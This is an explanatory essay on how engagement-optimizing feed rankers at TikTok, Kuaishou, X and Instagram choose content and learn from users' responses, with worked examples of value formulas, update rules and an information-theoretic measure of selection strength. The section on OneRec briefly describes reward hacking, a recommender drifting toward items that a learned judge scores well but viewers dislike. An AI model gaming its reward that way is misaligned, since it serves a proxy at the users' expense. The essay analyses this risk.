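# Engagement-optimizing feeds as selection scored by human behaviour

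## What a feed chooses from and what scores the choice

Social media and video apps such as TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, X and the Chinese app Kuaishou open to a feed, a sequence of posts or videos that software has picked for one user. Such software is called a recommender system. *How Platform Recommenders Work*, by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, defines a recommender system as an algorithm that takes a large set of items and determines which of them a user sees. A feed ranker is a recommender that scores candidate posts or videos for one user and determines which of them appear in the feed and in what order. Platforms train the scoring models on how people reacted to earlier items, so each day's reactions affect later choices.

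Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *SILC*, intercepted the traffic between TikTok's web version and its servers and found that the server sends an ordered list of about 30 videos. TikTok's app plays the list in order and requests the next one when five to ten videos remain. Instagram's lists contain 10 to 15 videos, and those of YouTube Shorts contain 15. A viewer can watch a video to the end or swipe after a second, but cannot skip it without seeing some of it, whereas on an older video site, a viewer clicks one or two titles on a page of suggestions and doesn't respond to the rest.

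The ranker draws the list from a candidate pool, which is all the items it could show that user at that moment. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, reports that the pool for Instagram Reels holds hundreds of millions of videos, of which an early stage of ranking scores about a thousand per request. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from Kuaishou, describes a pool on the scale of a billion items. The pool is smaller when a feed mostly shows accounts the user follows, because the candidates are largely what those accounts have posted since the user's last visit.

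Which videos get onto the list may matter more than their order within it. Masood and colleagues had 44 people watch their own TikTok feed for two ten-minute sessions, one of them with each list secretly shuffled, and the average engagement rating was 4.92 out of 7 both times. (A test of that size would miss the fraction-of-a-percent differences that platforms care about.)

A response is one recorded reaction by one user to one shown item, and skipping counts. TikTok says the reactions it predicts include likes, shares and comments, as well as finishing a video, skipping it, and spending a certain time on it. The last three require only that the viewer stay or leave, and they arrive quickly. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on short-video recommendation, treats a view as effective once it has passed seven seconds or reached the end of the video, and half the TikTok videos in the *SILC* sample ran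 23 seconds or less. The 100 volunteers who donated their viewing histories for *SILC* saw an average of 332 videos a day, and each video was a scored trial that required no rating from the viewer. They used TikTok regularly and nearly all were under 35, so the figure describes keen users.

Engagement is the set of measured responses that a platform tries to raise, such as clicks, watch time, replies, sessions and days of use. A ranker has to turn many kinds of response into one order, and the usual device is a value formula, a weighted sum of predicted responses whose weights the platform sets. X (2026), in the notes to the published code of its feed, gives the formula as

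Final score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

with fifteen actions. Liking, reposting and sharing carry positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting carry negative ones. "Optimizing for engagement" is a slight exaggeration even so. According to Thorburn and colleagues, no real platform optimizes for engagement alone, and the formulas typically include other terms, for instance a penalty for posts that look like low-quality news.

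Any claim about how well a ranker works also needs a baseline to compare it against. The baseline could be a time-ordered feed, a list of popular items, or last year's model, and the choice greatly changes the result. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026), on the recommender of the streaming service Yandex Music, reports a 4.53 percent gain in active users on smart speakers over a mature system with more than fifteen separate sources of candidates. The gain over a random shuffle of the catalogue would presumably have been far larger, but the engineers would have learned much less from it.

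### Outcomes and internal judges

An editor with two headlines for one article can pick the better one by taste, or show each to half the readers and keep whichever gets more people to open the article. The second method is outcome-scored selection, which means choosing among candidates by what happened when they were tried in the world. Picking by taste relies on an internal judge, an evaluator inside the selecting system that assesses candidates before they are tried. Software can contain internal judges too, such as a chess program's estimate of a position or a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an output).

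A feed uses both predictions and outcomes. When a request arrives, nobody has yet reacted in that setting to most of the thousand videos under consideration, so the feed chooses using predictions. It then shows a few videos and uses the viewer's responses to correct later predictions. Outcomes therefore score the ranker directly but the videos only in part, since a video that the ranker never shows gets no outcome.

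Kuaishou has tried training a feed each way. Its OneRec system generates recommendations with one large model, where older systems pass candidates through a chain of smaller ones, and the first version learned partly from an internal judge. The *OneRec Technical Report* notes that a good recommendation is much harder to define than a correct answer in mathematics. As the judge, the engineers used a network that combines clicks, likes, comments and watch time into one personalized preference score. For each user in a random one percent, the system generated 512 candidate videos, the network scored them, and training made the recommender more likely to choose high-scoring videos. The judge could score videos that no user had seen, but those scores could be wrong. A recommender trained against a judge may drift towards items that score well with the judge and poorly with viewers, which engineers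 call reward hacking.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on real viewing instead. A video counted as a success if its watch time ranked high against the same user's record for videos of similar length, and as a failure if the user marked a dislike. In live tests against the first OneRec, training on real viewing raised time in the app by 0.299 percent, and training with the judge raised it by 0.269 percent. On Kuaishou Lite, the company's second app, the figures were 0.213 and 0.163 percent. But comments on the main app rose far more with the judge, by 15.5 percent compared with 0.9 percent for real viewing.

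This result seems to be weaker support for scoring by outcomes rather than by a judge than Kuaishou's engineers take it to be. In one arm, only watch time earned positive reward, while the judge's score also included likes and comments, so the result may be due more to what each score contained than to whether it came from outcomes or a judge. The figures also don't show reward hacking, because the additional comments came from real users. The judge had learned from recorded responses, but it scored these particular videos without a check from viewers.

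Most searches that rely on outcomes get few of them, partly because results can be slow to arrive. A drug trial takes years to produce a result and a product launch takes months, while a swipe takes seconds. Outcomes are also noisy. A patient may recover or a customer may buy for many reasons besides the thing on trial, so an experimenter needs many repetitions to detect a small difference. A standard rule of thumb is that each of two groups needs about 16c²/d² people, where d is the relative difference to detect and c is the metric's standard deviation divided by its mean. If c is 1, a trial with 1,000 people per group can reliably detect a difference of about 13 percent, but detecting a difference of 0.1 percent takes 16 million people per group.

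Very few organizations can run that second test, but the operator of a large feed can run it routinely. *Personalized Tree-Based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short Video Recommendation* (2025) describes an experiment on Kuaishou's main page that gave 20 percent of traffic to a new model and 20 percent to the old one for a week. Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users, so each model could have served about 80 million people. A failed video also wastes only one place in a list and a few seconds of the viewer's time, far less than a failed drug candidate, which uses up laboratory work and exposes patients to risk.

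Feeds get data on swipes and watch time quickly and in abundance, but rare or late responses remain hard to learn from even at this scale. *Chain Dimension Scaling* (2026), a paper from another large short-video platform, mentions responses that occur only once in 10,000 to 100,000 cases. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), which describes a training system at TikTok's parent company ByteDance, points out that a user may take several days to buy an item after seeing it.

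### Three loops

Responses alter what a feed shows by three routes, which run at very different speeds. One is the training loop, in which responses automatically update the ranker's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its predictions, without anyone having to approve the update. Liu and colleagues described sending new parameters, at intervals of minutes, to the machines that serve users. At Yandex Music, the time from a listener's action to a live model that has trained on it is 45 minutes at the median and an hour at the 99th percentile, including a deliberate wait of at least 15 minutes to collect the listening session. Instagram Reels now refreshes its stored numerical descriptions of individual videos in about 20 seconds, according to Na and colleagues. *TubiFM* (2026) describes a model at the streaming service Tubi that retrains once a day.

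In the launch loop, engineers change the ranker, test the new version on a random share of users, and keep it if the metrics rise. The test alone took a week at Kuaishou and at Tubi, and ten days on the platform in *Chain Dimension Scaling*, not counting the time to design and build the change. Some candidates fail to replace the existing system. Tubi adopted its new model for search and for ordering rows of titles, but reported its use for ranking individual titles only as an experiment.

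The gains from one launch are often small. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *UniFormer* that a new design for Kuaishou's ranking model raised time spent in its two apps by 0.102 and 0.260 percent, and published results probably overrepresent successes. But gains can accumulate, as when Sona's 4.53 percent came on top of the gains from four earlier generations of models. A platform also usually changes the weights in the value formula through the launch loop, which changes what the training loop optimizes for.

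In the creator loop, people who make posts copy what the ranker has rewarded, which can happen without anyone at the platform intending it. This changes the candidate pool itself, while the training and launch loops change how a ranker treats that pool. Each turn of the creator loop takes as long as a creator needs to see how a video did and make another. For short video, a reasonable guess is days to weeks, and longer for a new style to spread.

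Kuaishou has automated something similar for advertising. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a system that infers users' interests and generates advertising videos to fit them. Generating videos takes far too long to do while a user waits, so the system makes them in the background and stores them for the app to serve.

### What "powerful" could mean

In their 2019 essay for effective altruists, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon wrote that "one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world" was raising clicks, time spent and daily users. They cited thousands of engineers, the most advanced machine learning, and a significant fraction of the world's computing power. Heavy spending on such inputs is a reason to expect a strong process, but it is compatible with a fairly weak one, because a tenth of a percent of several hundred million people's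 time may be worth the money.

"Powerful" can also mean several things, and one can be true without the others. It can mean many trials, which is hard to dispute, since Kuaishou's training pipeline for OneRec took in about 18 billion samples a day. It can mean strong selection among items, so that what a user sees scores far above what some baseline would have served. Narrowing hundreds of millions of videos to a dozen or so doesn't establish this, because a useless score would discard just as many. Or it can mean large effects on people, on how they spend their time, what they believe, or, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued, what they come to prefer.

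A feed could run billions of trials and gain little information from most of them, if they repeated what earlier trials had established. It could select very well and still change people little, by showing each viewer what they would have searched for anyway. A feed with hardly any personal selection could still have a large effect by filling two hours a day, as broadcast television did.

These differences came up in the comments on the essay, where Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the evidence of harm was thin. He was unconvinced either that recommenders posed a major problem or that they did not. In 2021 a note was added to the essay conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative" but saying that the main argument did not strongly depend on it. The concession is about effects on people and does not change the claim about optimization.

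An engineer on Netflix's recommender guaranteed that people would prefer Netflix's and YouTube's recommendations to a uniformly random selection, which is about the weakest baseline available. Another commenter replied that they had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they spent more time there than they wanted. Both could be right, since the engineer was comparing recommendations with random videos and the other commenter was comparing them with no recommendations.

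Judging the strength of such a loop first requires knowing how one response changes the next ranking, what can be learned from all the responses together, and how much engagement the ranker adds over a stated baseline. The next questions are which options and late effects the loop misses, and whether engagement tracks what users want. These answers are needed before asking whether feeds change users and creators, and before asking the same questions about language models that companies train on user responses.

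## Tracing how a response changes the next ranking

Most large feeds go through the same steps for each request. The software removes forbidden posts, retrieves a manageable number of candidates, predicts how the user would respond to each one, turns the predictions into a score, adjusts the order, and displays the top of the list. Afterwards it logs what the user did, matches each response to the display that prompted it, and updates the model. Thorburn and colleagues reconstructed the steps up to display from company blog posts, papers by employees, journalism, and leaks, because the platforms keep their algorithms private.

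X is now a partial exception. On 13 August 2026 it published the working weights of its For You feed and the code that filters posts, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said in an interview quoted on Slashdot that people outside the company can run the ranker themselves. Most of the figures for X below come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, so a few may be wrong. The published code may also differ from what X runs. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in July that outside reviewers would compare the two, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

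### From the pool to the candidates

Thorburn and colleagues describe moderation as the first step, in which automated filters remove some items for every user and mark others to be ranked lower later. X does much of this after ranking. It picks 50 posts, checks whether the viewer may see each one, and shows 35, so the spare 15 can replace posts that fail. The checks are stricter for strangers' posts, and 26 of them don't apply when the viewer follows the author. Those 26 include spam classifiers that engineers tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, so a post can reach only its author's followers.

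The pool is far too large for the main model to score, so retrieval (or candidate generation) uses a calculation that takes less computing. A common method gives each user and each item an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns from past responses. To score a match, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. A user at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.75 with a post at (0.8, 0.3) and 0.27 with a post at (0.2, 0.9). Real embeddings are much longer, and their individual numbers have no obvious meaning. Because the items' embeddings exist before the request arrives, the software can look up the closest ones without going through the whole pool.

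Thorburn and colleagues describe a cut from potentially millions of items to about 500. X gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and others from an embedding search, then narrows these to 50 and then 35. On Instagram Reels, retrieval cuts the pool by a factor of hundreds of thousands, to about a thousand videos, and the later stages together cut it by at most another factor of a hundred. Retrieval uses the crudest calculation but discards most of the videos, and a video it drops has no other chance in that request.

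### Predictions, weights and one score

For each remaining candidate, the main model estimates the probability of every response the platform has chosen to predict. X's August code has about sixty predictions, up from fifteen in the earlier notes. These include whether the viewer will copy the link, whether they will follow the author, and how many seconds they will spend on the post.

The value formula then combines these predictions into one number. Suppose a platform predicts three responses and weights a like at 1, a reply at 10 and a long watch at 2. Two posts are candidates for the next place in the feed.

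| | Probability of a like (weight 1) | Probability of a reply (weight 10) | Probability of a long watch (weight 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.030 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Post A scores 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.60 = 0.72, and post B scores 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.74. B ranks first, although the user is more likely to like A and more likely to watch it for a long time. If the platform halves the reply weight to 5, A ranks first, with 0.71 to B's 0.59. The order flips at a reply weight of about 9.3. The predictions stay the same, and only the reply weight, which someone at the platform chose, changes.

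People choose these weights directly or indirectly. Thorburn and colleagues mention platforms that let an algorithm find the weights that most improve one overriding metric, such as retention (whether users keep coming back). On those platforms, people choose the metric. They also mention that engineers adjust weights after a redesign, because a bigger like button brings in more likes and each one means less.

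X gives a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report minus 234. Each weight multiplies the probability that one viewer will take that action, not a count of what other people did, so users who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken. If the model predicts a one in a thousand chance that this viewer will report the post, the score falls by 0.234, about as much as a 47 percent chance of a like would add. According to the code, some weights are large partly because the actions are rare. Time has a weight of 0.004 per predicted second, so thirty seconds add 0.12, as much as a 24 percent chance of a like.

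The weights also change over time. Twitter (now X) published its formula in 2023. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, quoted a reading in which a like was worth half a repost and a reply was worth 27 reposts, or 54 likes. A reply is now worth ten likes, but the two ratios are not strictly comparable because the prediction models have also changed. The Knight First Amendment Institute noticed in 2023 that the published file had already changed once since its release.

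The code and the reasons for one recent change to X's feed are both public. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a boost for posts by mutuals (people who follow each other). *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes his explanation that data on mutuals had been missing from the algorithm, and that replies had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". 404 Media reported that Bier later gave another reason, which was that the reply predictor had contributed most to users seeing ragebait (posts that provoke anger), because angry replies led the feed to show more of it.

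Bier described the remedy as a "15x boost" for friends' posts. In the code, it appears to add 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making the weight four times as large. A mutual's post with a 3 percent chance of a reply gains 0.45, nearly as much as a guaranteed like would add, and one with a 0.2 percent chance gains 0.03. A stranger's enraging post keeps its score but faces stronger competition from friends' posts.

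### Reordering and display

Sorting by score alone can fill a feed with one author or one heated news story, because the formula scores each post separately. Platforms therefore adjust the order. Thorburn and colleagues report that YouTube has experimented with limiting how many closely similar videos may appear in any stretch of the list. On X, an author's second post keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third keeps 43.75 percent, with a floor of 25 percent. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75 percent, as do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. Another step weighs score against similarity among roughly the top 150 posts. Ad placement can then move posts again, because X puts ads only beside suitable posts.

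These adjustments are large compared with the score differences that the predictions produce. Posts A and B were 0.02 apart at a reply weight of 10 and 0.12 apart at a weight of 5. At either weight, a 25 percent discount on one post would put the other first.

The ranker at X also does some exploration, showing items to learn how people respond to them. It can raise one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around slot 15 or 16. That is one place in 35, or just under 3 percent of the feed, and the share of actual views is probably smaller because some people stop scrolling before they reach it. The code also contains a more elaborate method that draws a random value from the range of plausible like rates for each new post and picks the post with the highest draw. A post with few views has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw.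 X has this method switched off by default.

A response often comes too late to affect the next item on the screen. On TikTok, a reaction to the first video in a list can't alter the rest of that list. X stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and a user who refreshes within that time may get a feed built from the old scores.

### From a display to new parameters

A response can change later predictions without any training. The user's recent actions are part of the model's input, so someone who has just replied to three posts about chess will get different predictions from the same parameters. X's model combines this recent history with a longer-lasting embedding of the user. Training takes longer, but it changes parameters that also affect predictions for other people.

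Liu and colleagues describe the training half of the loop in Monolith, ByteDance's system. One log records each request's features, the facts about the user, item and setting used to make a prediction, and another records what users did. Records can arrive out of order, so each request has a unique key, and the software joins records that share a key into one training example. The system keeps features in memory for a while and then on disk, so it can match a purchase to an item shown several days earlier. Any such system must also set how long to wait before counting a lack of response as a no. A short wait gives fresher examples, but some are wrong because the user responds later.

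Non-responses can outnumber responses by orders of magnitude, so Monolith trains on a sample of them and corrects its predictions afterwards. Suppose 1 percent of viewers reply and the system keeps one non-reply in ten. Replies then make up 9.2 percent of the training examples, so the model predicts a 9.2 percent chance of a reply. Subtracting the natural logarithm of 10 from the log odds brings the prediction back to 1 percent. A platform that skipped this correction would, in effect, unintentionally multiply its reply weight by about nine.

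The update itself is simple. Let p be the predicted probability and let y be 1 if the response happened and 0 if it didn't. The usual measure of error is

Error = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

and training moves the log odds of the prediction in proportion to y − p. Say the feed shows post B, with its reply probability of 0.03, and the user scrolls past. The push is then −0.03. A reply would have given a push of +0.97, about 32 times as strong. If exactly 3 viewers in 100 reply, the pushes cancel and the prediction stays where it is. If fewer do, it sinks. Once B's reply probability has fallen to 0.027, its score is 0.71, and post A, at 0.72, goes ahead of it. One skipped post rarely changes an order by itself, but the skips of many similar viewers add up.

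Some new parameters reach users sooner than others. Monolith's models take up several terabytes, mostly embeddings for particular users, items and other identifiers. Only a small fraction of these embeddings change in any minute, so the system sends just the changed ones to the machines that serve users, at intervals of minutes. Liu and colleagues calculate that 100,000 changed embeddings of 1,024 numbers each come to about 400 megabytes. New data about a particular video can therefore affect rankings within minutes. The neural network that combines the embeddings changes slowly, and the system sends its parameters once a day, at a quiet hour such as midnight.

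The benefit of this speed is less clear. Liu and colleagues simulated different update intervals on a week of public ad-click data, training on five days and testing on two. They measured AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen click a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-click. Without updates during the two test days, the model reached about 79.4 percent. Updating every five hours raised this to 79.66, every hour to 79.78, and every half hour to 79.80, so five-hour updates achieved about two thirds of the gain from half-hour updates.

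The Monolith paper's live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models found a far larger effect, with AUC 14 to 18 percent higher under continuous training than under batch training. But the test did not compare intervals of minutes with intervals of hours, and it involved ads, which may come and go faster than most videos. The paper names BytePlus Recommend as the product that uses Monolith and does not mention TikTok, so its intervals are only a guide to what TikTok does.

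### Newer models and what they replaced

Older ranking models depend on many features that engineers designed by hand, such as how often a user clicked on sport in the past week. In 2024 Meta published HSTU (hierarchical sequential transduction unit), a design that replaces most of these features with the user's history, written as one long sequence of items and actions. The network predicts what the user will do with a candidate item, much as a language model predicts the next word, and a version for retrieval predicts the next item. A platform can still feed HSTU's predictions into the same kind of value formula it used with older models.

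X's ranker has a similar structure. In the May 2026 version of SpaceXAI's *x-algorithm* code, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) adapted from Grok predicts the probabilities that go into the value formula. The August model scores each candidate against the viewer's history, independently of the other candidates. A post's score therefore doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch, so stored scores can be safely reused.

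*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kuaishou model that replaced retrieval as well as ranking. Each video has a short code, and the model generates the codes of the videos to show, as a language model generates words. It generates the list for a whole session, so the choice of one video can depend on the others. X can do this only by reordering its list afterwards. Watch time on Kuaishou rose by 1.6 percent, and *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) puts the running cost at 10.6 percent of the cost of the old chain of models, partly because the stages no longer have to pass data to each other.

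OneRec's training also differs from ordinary prediction. After learning to generate lists, the model goes through a phase of direct preference optimization, or DPO, a method that engineers first used on language models. A reward model scores lists that the recommender has generated, and the scores yield pairs of a better list w and a worse list l. Training then reduces

Loss = −ln σ(β [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))])

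Here π is the probability the model now assigns to a list, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this phase. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. The loss falls as the better list becomes more probable relative to the worse one. *ReAlign* (2026) cites similar training in online shopping search and in advertising, where a system called GR4AD gives more weight to pairs that matter more for overall ranking quality.

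### Where the optimizing happens

The learned part of most feed rankers is trained to predict engagement accurately, so the common claim that feed algorithms learn to maximize engagement is not quite right. The error measure above is lowest when the predicted probabilities match what users do. If nobody likes a certain post and the model puts the chance of a like near zero, training has nothing to correct, and making likes more common would not lower the error.

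The pressure towards engagement comes from how the value formula weights the predictions and the software sorts by the result. If the signs of the weights were reversed, the same predictor would produce a feed that avoids items likely to get replies or long watches.

The launch loop adds more pressure on every part of the system. Engineers would probably reject a new predictor that was more accurate but lowered time spent, and they would probably keep a change that raised daily use even if nobody knew why. The launch loop can therefore select for engagement even in a model trained only for accuracy. It can also capture slower effects. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, argue that most recommenders of any importance optimize short-sightedly, one recommendation to one user at a time. A week-long test at least measures whether people came back on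 later days.

One possible objection is that a predictor could also become more accurate by making people more predictable. An ordinary update doesn't push in that direction, because it fits the parameters to past responses and ignores how the new parameters will affect later ones. But a model that made people more predictable could still get through the launch loop if predictable users spent more time in the app. Whether that happens is an empirical question and can't be inferred from the training method.

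Sorting also favours candidates whose scores are too high by mistake. If a thousand candidates were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent and normally distributed, the top candidate's score would be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. When the feed shows that candidate, users' responses bring its score back down. A candidate whose score is too low by mistake may never be corrected, because the feed doesn't show it.

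"Learns to maximize" is a fair description of models like OneRec that train directly on reward, since each update makes high-reward lists more likely. People still decide what goes into the reward, which may include the same clicks, likes and watch time as a value formula, but the model's parameters hold the trade-off between them. An engineer can halve the reply weight in a value formula and get a different order at the next full request, whereas a model trained on the old reward needs more training before its lists change. The model's ranking is also harder to check from outside. With a value formula, anyone who has the weights and predictions can recompute the scores that put post B ahead of post A. A generated list has no such scores to recompute, so an outsider would need to know the reward and experiment on the model. The reward can also cover a whole session, or later visits if engineers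 use reinforcement learning over long sequences.

### What to ask a platform for

Someone assessing a particular feed should first ask which responses the platform logs and trains on, including passive ones such as time on screen, and how long the system waits for late ones. They should also ask for the weights, since a list of signals is of little use without them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that in October Musk described new models for predicting how long people view a post and whether they read to the end, but X has not explained how much these will count relative to the existing signals. The assessor should also ask about adjustments made after the weighted sum, and about past changes to the weights and the reasons for them. For a model that trains on reward, they should ask for the definition of the reward in place of the weights.

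A single figure for the update interval can mislead. ByteDance's Monolith updated some parameters at intervals of minutes and others daily, and the recent history in a model's input can change the ranking sooner than either update. An assessor should ask about each of these separately, and about how long the system keeps using lists and stored scores.

The last thing to ask for is the share of traffic that goes to exploration, as a percentage of posts people saw and not of slots in the feed. It also matters how the software picks those posts. If it picks the new posts the model already rates highest, the responses will reveal little about the rest of the pool. Even a small share picked at random would show how far off the model's low predictions are.

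## Counting the responses and what they can teach

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives a detailed count of what one feed collects. It reports an experiment with sleep reminders on a short-video app, which it describes as one of the largest in China, with over 400 million daily users. A typical user went through about 400 videos a day, watched 120 of them for five seconds or more, and spent roughly 1.8 hours in the app.

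Multiplying users by videos per user gives 160 billion displays a day, or about 1.9 million a second. This could easily be off by tens of percent, because it combines a rounded count of users with a figure for a typical user. But the order of magnitude is right for regular users, since the *SILC* volunteers averaged 332 TikTok videos a day.

The number of training examples may be much smaller. Kuaishou, which has a similar number of users, trained OneRec on about 18 billion samples a day, or about 45 per user. The two companies may count differently, and a platform can discard most of its non-responses before training, as ByteDance's Monolith does.

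Meta is larger, but its public figures are less useful here. Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) estimates that 3.56 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in March, and its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) puts the number at 3.6 billion. Both totals include people who only send messages on WhatsApp. If each of Instagram's 2 billion daily users saw just 50 posts a day, that app alone would account for 100 billion displays a day.

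Updates also take time. With Yandex Music's median delay of 45 minutes, a feed that shows videos 160 billion times a day would show them another 5 billion times before it learned from a given response.

What the ranker learns about a video also goes out of date. Meta said in April 2026 that same-day posts made up more than 30 percent of recommended Reels on both Instagram and Facebook, over twice the share a year earlier. On the July call, it said that over half of the recommended content in Instagram's main Feed was less than a day old. The ranker needs to make good predictions about posts this new before many people have responded to them. Meta now runs every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram through a language model that analyzes its topic and tone, and said that its largest ranking models can identify high-quality Reels as soon as they are created. These predictions are presumably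 based on how people responded to similar videos in the past.

### What one response can teach

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A lopsided question yields less on average, because the answer is usually the expected one. If yes has probability p, the average information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If users like 3 percent of the videos they see, a like carries about 5 bits and a non-like only 0.04, for an average of 0.19 bits per video. The likes and non-likes of a user who sees 400 videos a day therefore carry at most about 78 bits, roughly the storage needed for ten letters of plain text. For 400 million users, the total is about 31 billion bits a day, or just under four gigabytes.

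Watching is more informative than liking. The users Luo and colleagues describe watched 30 percent of their videos for at least five seconds. A response that common carries up to 0.88 bits per video, or about 350 bits a day, more than four times as much as likes. The information from the two overlaps, since people mostly like videos they also watch.

Even these modest totals are upper limits, because they include noise and things the model could already predict. Suppose the model gives even odds that a user likes either 1 percent or 5 percent of cookery videos. It then predicts a 3 percent chance of a like on the next one, so the response will carry 0.19 bits on average. If the model knew the user's true rate, there would still be an average of 0.18 bits of uncertainty about the response, which may depend on the user's mood or on whether the phone rings. Only the difference, about 0.011 bits,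 helps identify the true rate. The user would have to see more than ninety cookery videos to settle it completely.

Each additional view of a video adds less information about its appeal than the one before. After 3,200 views, the standard error of a 3 percent like rate is about a tenth of the rate itself. Another 3,200 views lower it only to about 7 percent of the rate, since halving the error takes four times the data. Most of a hit's ten million views therefore add almost nothing to what the platform knows about its average appeal. If the feed spread its displays evenly, which no feed does, 160 billion displays would give each of 50 million videos 3,200 views.

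A ranker needs more than averages because it has to choose for one person, who normally sees a given video once. It can predict that person's response only from their reactions to other videos and from other users' reactions to this one. How much a platform learns therefore depends on both how many responses it collects and how well its model connects them. Meta reported in April that it had doubled the length of the user histories it trains on at Instagram and had added more detail to them about each past interaction. Both changes are ways to learn more from responses the company had already recorded.

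### Yudkowsky's measure and its critics

The amount a ranker learns is a separate matter from how strongly it selects. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure of selection that applies to any process with a goal. It requires an ordering of outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline distribution that gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimizing. The measure is then

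Optimization power = log₂(1 / probability that the baseline does at least as well)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a process that reaches the second-best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely, the baseline does at least that well a quarter of the time, so the process has achieved 2 bits of optimisation. Each additional bit halves how often the baseline would do as well, so a one-in-a-million result counts as 19.9 bits.

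Critics on the same forum soon found several difficulties that matter for feeds. One is that the measure depends heavily on the baseline. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the right default distribution was "the entire problem". Suppose only one random video in a thousand would do as well as the one a feed shows. The feed's choice is then worth about 10 bits of selection over a random draw. If one in eight videos from a list of popular videos would do as well, the same choice is worth only 3 bits over the list.

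Another commenter objected that the measure describes what an observer knows rather than the process itself, since an observer who knew exactly what would happen would never find the result improbable. A defender replied that the probability is conditional on there being no optimizer, whatever the observer believes. The objection has less force for feeds, because once someone has chosen a baseline, such as random or popular videos, a platform can estimate its probabilities by showing those videos to a sample of users and recording how they respond.

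Bits also depend only on how outcomes are ranked, not on how far apart they are. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that this is a limit of the problem, not of the measure. If half of all solutions already score 0.99 out of 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more can hardly help. This seems right, but it means that many bits don't imply a large benefit. For example, someone who happily watches any football clip to the end gains little from the best clip in a million.

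The size of the benefit is hard to include in the formula. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers using the share of the baseline's expected value, measured relative to the worst possible outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding an imaginary catastrophe with zero probability can push this share arbitrarily close to zero. The post offers no satisfactory replacement. For a feed, the practical solution is probably to report bits alongside an ordinary quantity such as minutes watched.

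The formula doesn't include effort either. A critic of the original post complained that the formula takes no account of the number of trials, so a program that tries everything gets full marks. Others replied that one should measure a whole system, including its deadline, in which case a program that runs out of time scores nothing. A feed ranker has a deadline, because the user is waiting. But the measure doesn't include its 160 billion daily displays, and a ranker could collect all of them and still select poorly.

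### From nominal bits to delivered bits

The measure is meaningless if outcomes are ranked by the ranker's own score, because the top video in a million then always gets about 20 bits, even if the scores are random numbers. These are nominal bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates for each place. Delivered bits are measured by ordering the videos by how the viewer actually responds, and they equal the nominal bits only if the score is perfect.

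The gap depends on the correlation between score and true response, which is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. If both follow normal distributions, the highest of a million scores is on average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected response is that number multiplied by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, the expected response is 1.46 standard deviations above the mean, which about 7 percent of random videos would match or exceed. The ranker therefore achieves 3.8 of its nominal 20 bits. Using a perfect score to pick the best of nine random videos would do as well on average.

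At a correlation of 0.6, the expected response is 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, which one random video in about 570 would match, and the ranker delivers about 9 bits. (These figures are the bits of the average response. Averaging the bits over all possible responses, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does, gives 4.3 in place of 3.8.)

| Candidates for one place | Nominal bits | Delivered bits at a correlation of 0.3 | Delivered bits at a correlation of 0.6 |
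|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 million | 20 | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 4.9 | 12.9 |

At a correlation of 0.3, enlarging the pool from a million to a billion videos adds 10 nominal bits but only about 1 delivered bit. Doubling the correlation adds more than 5 delivered bits without adding videos. Pool size is therefore a poor guide to a feed's strength, and better predictions help the platform far more than additional candidates do.

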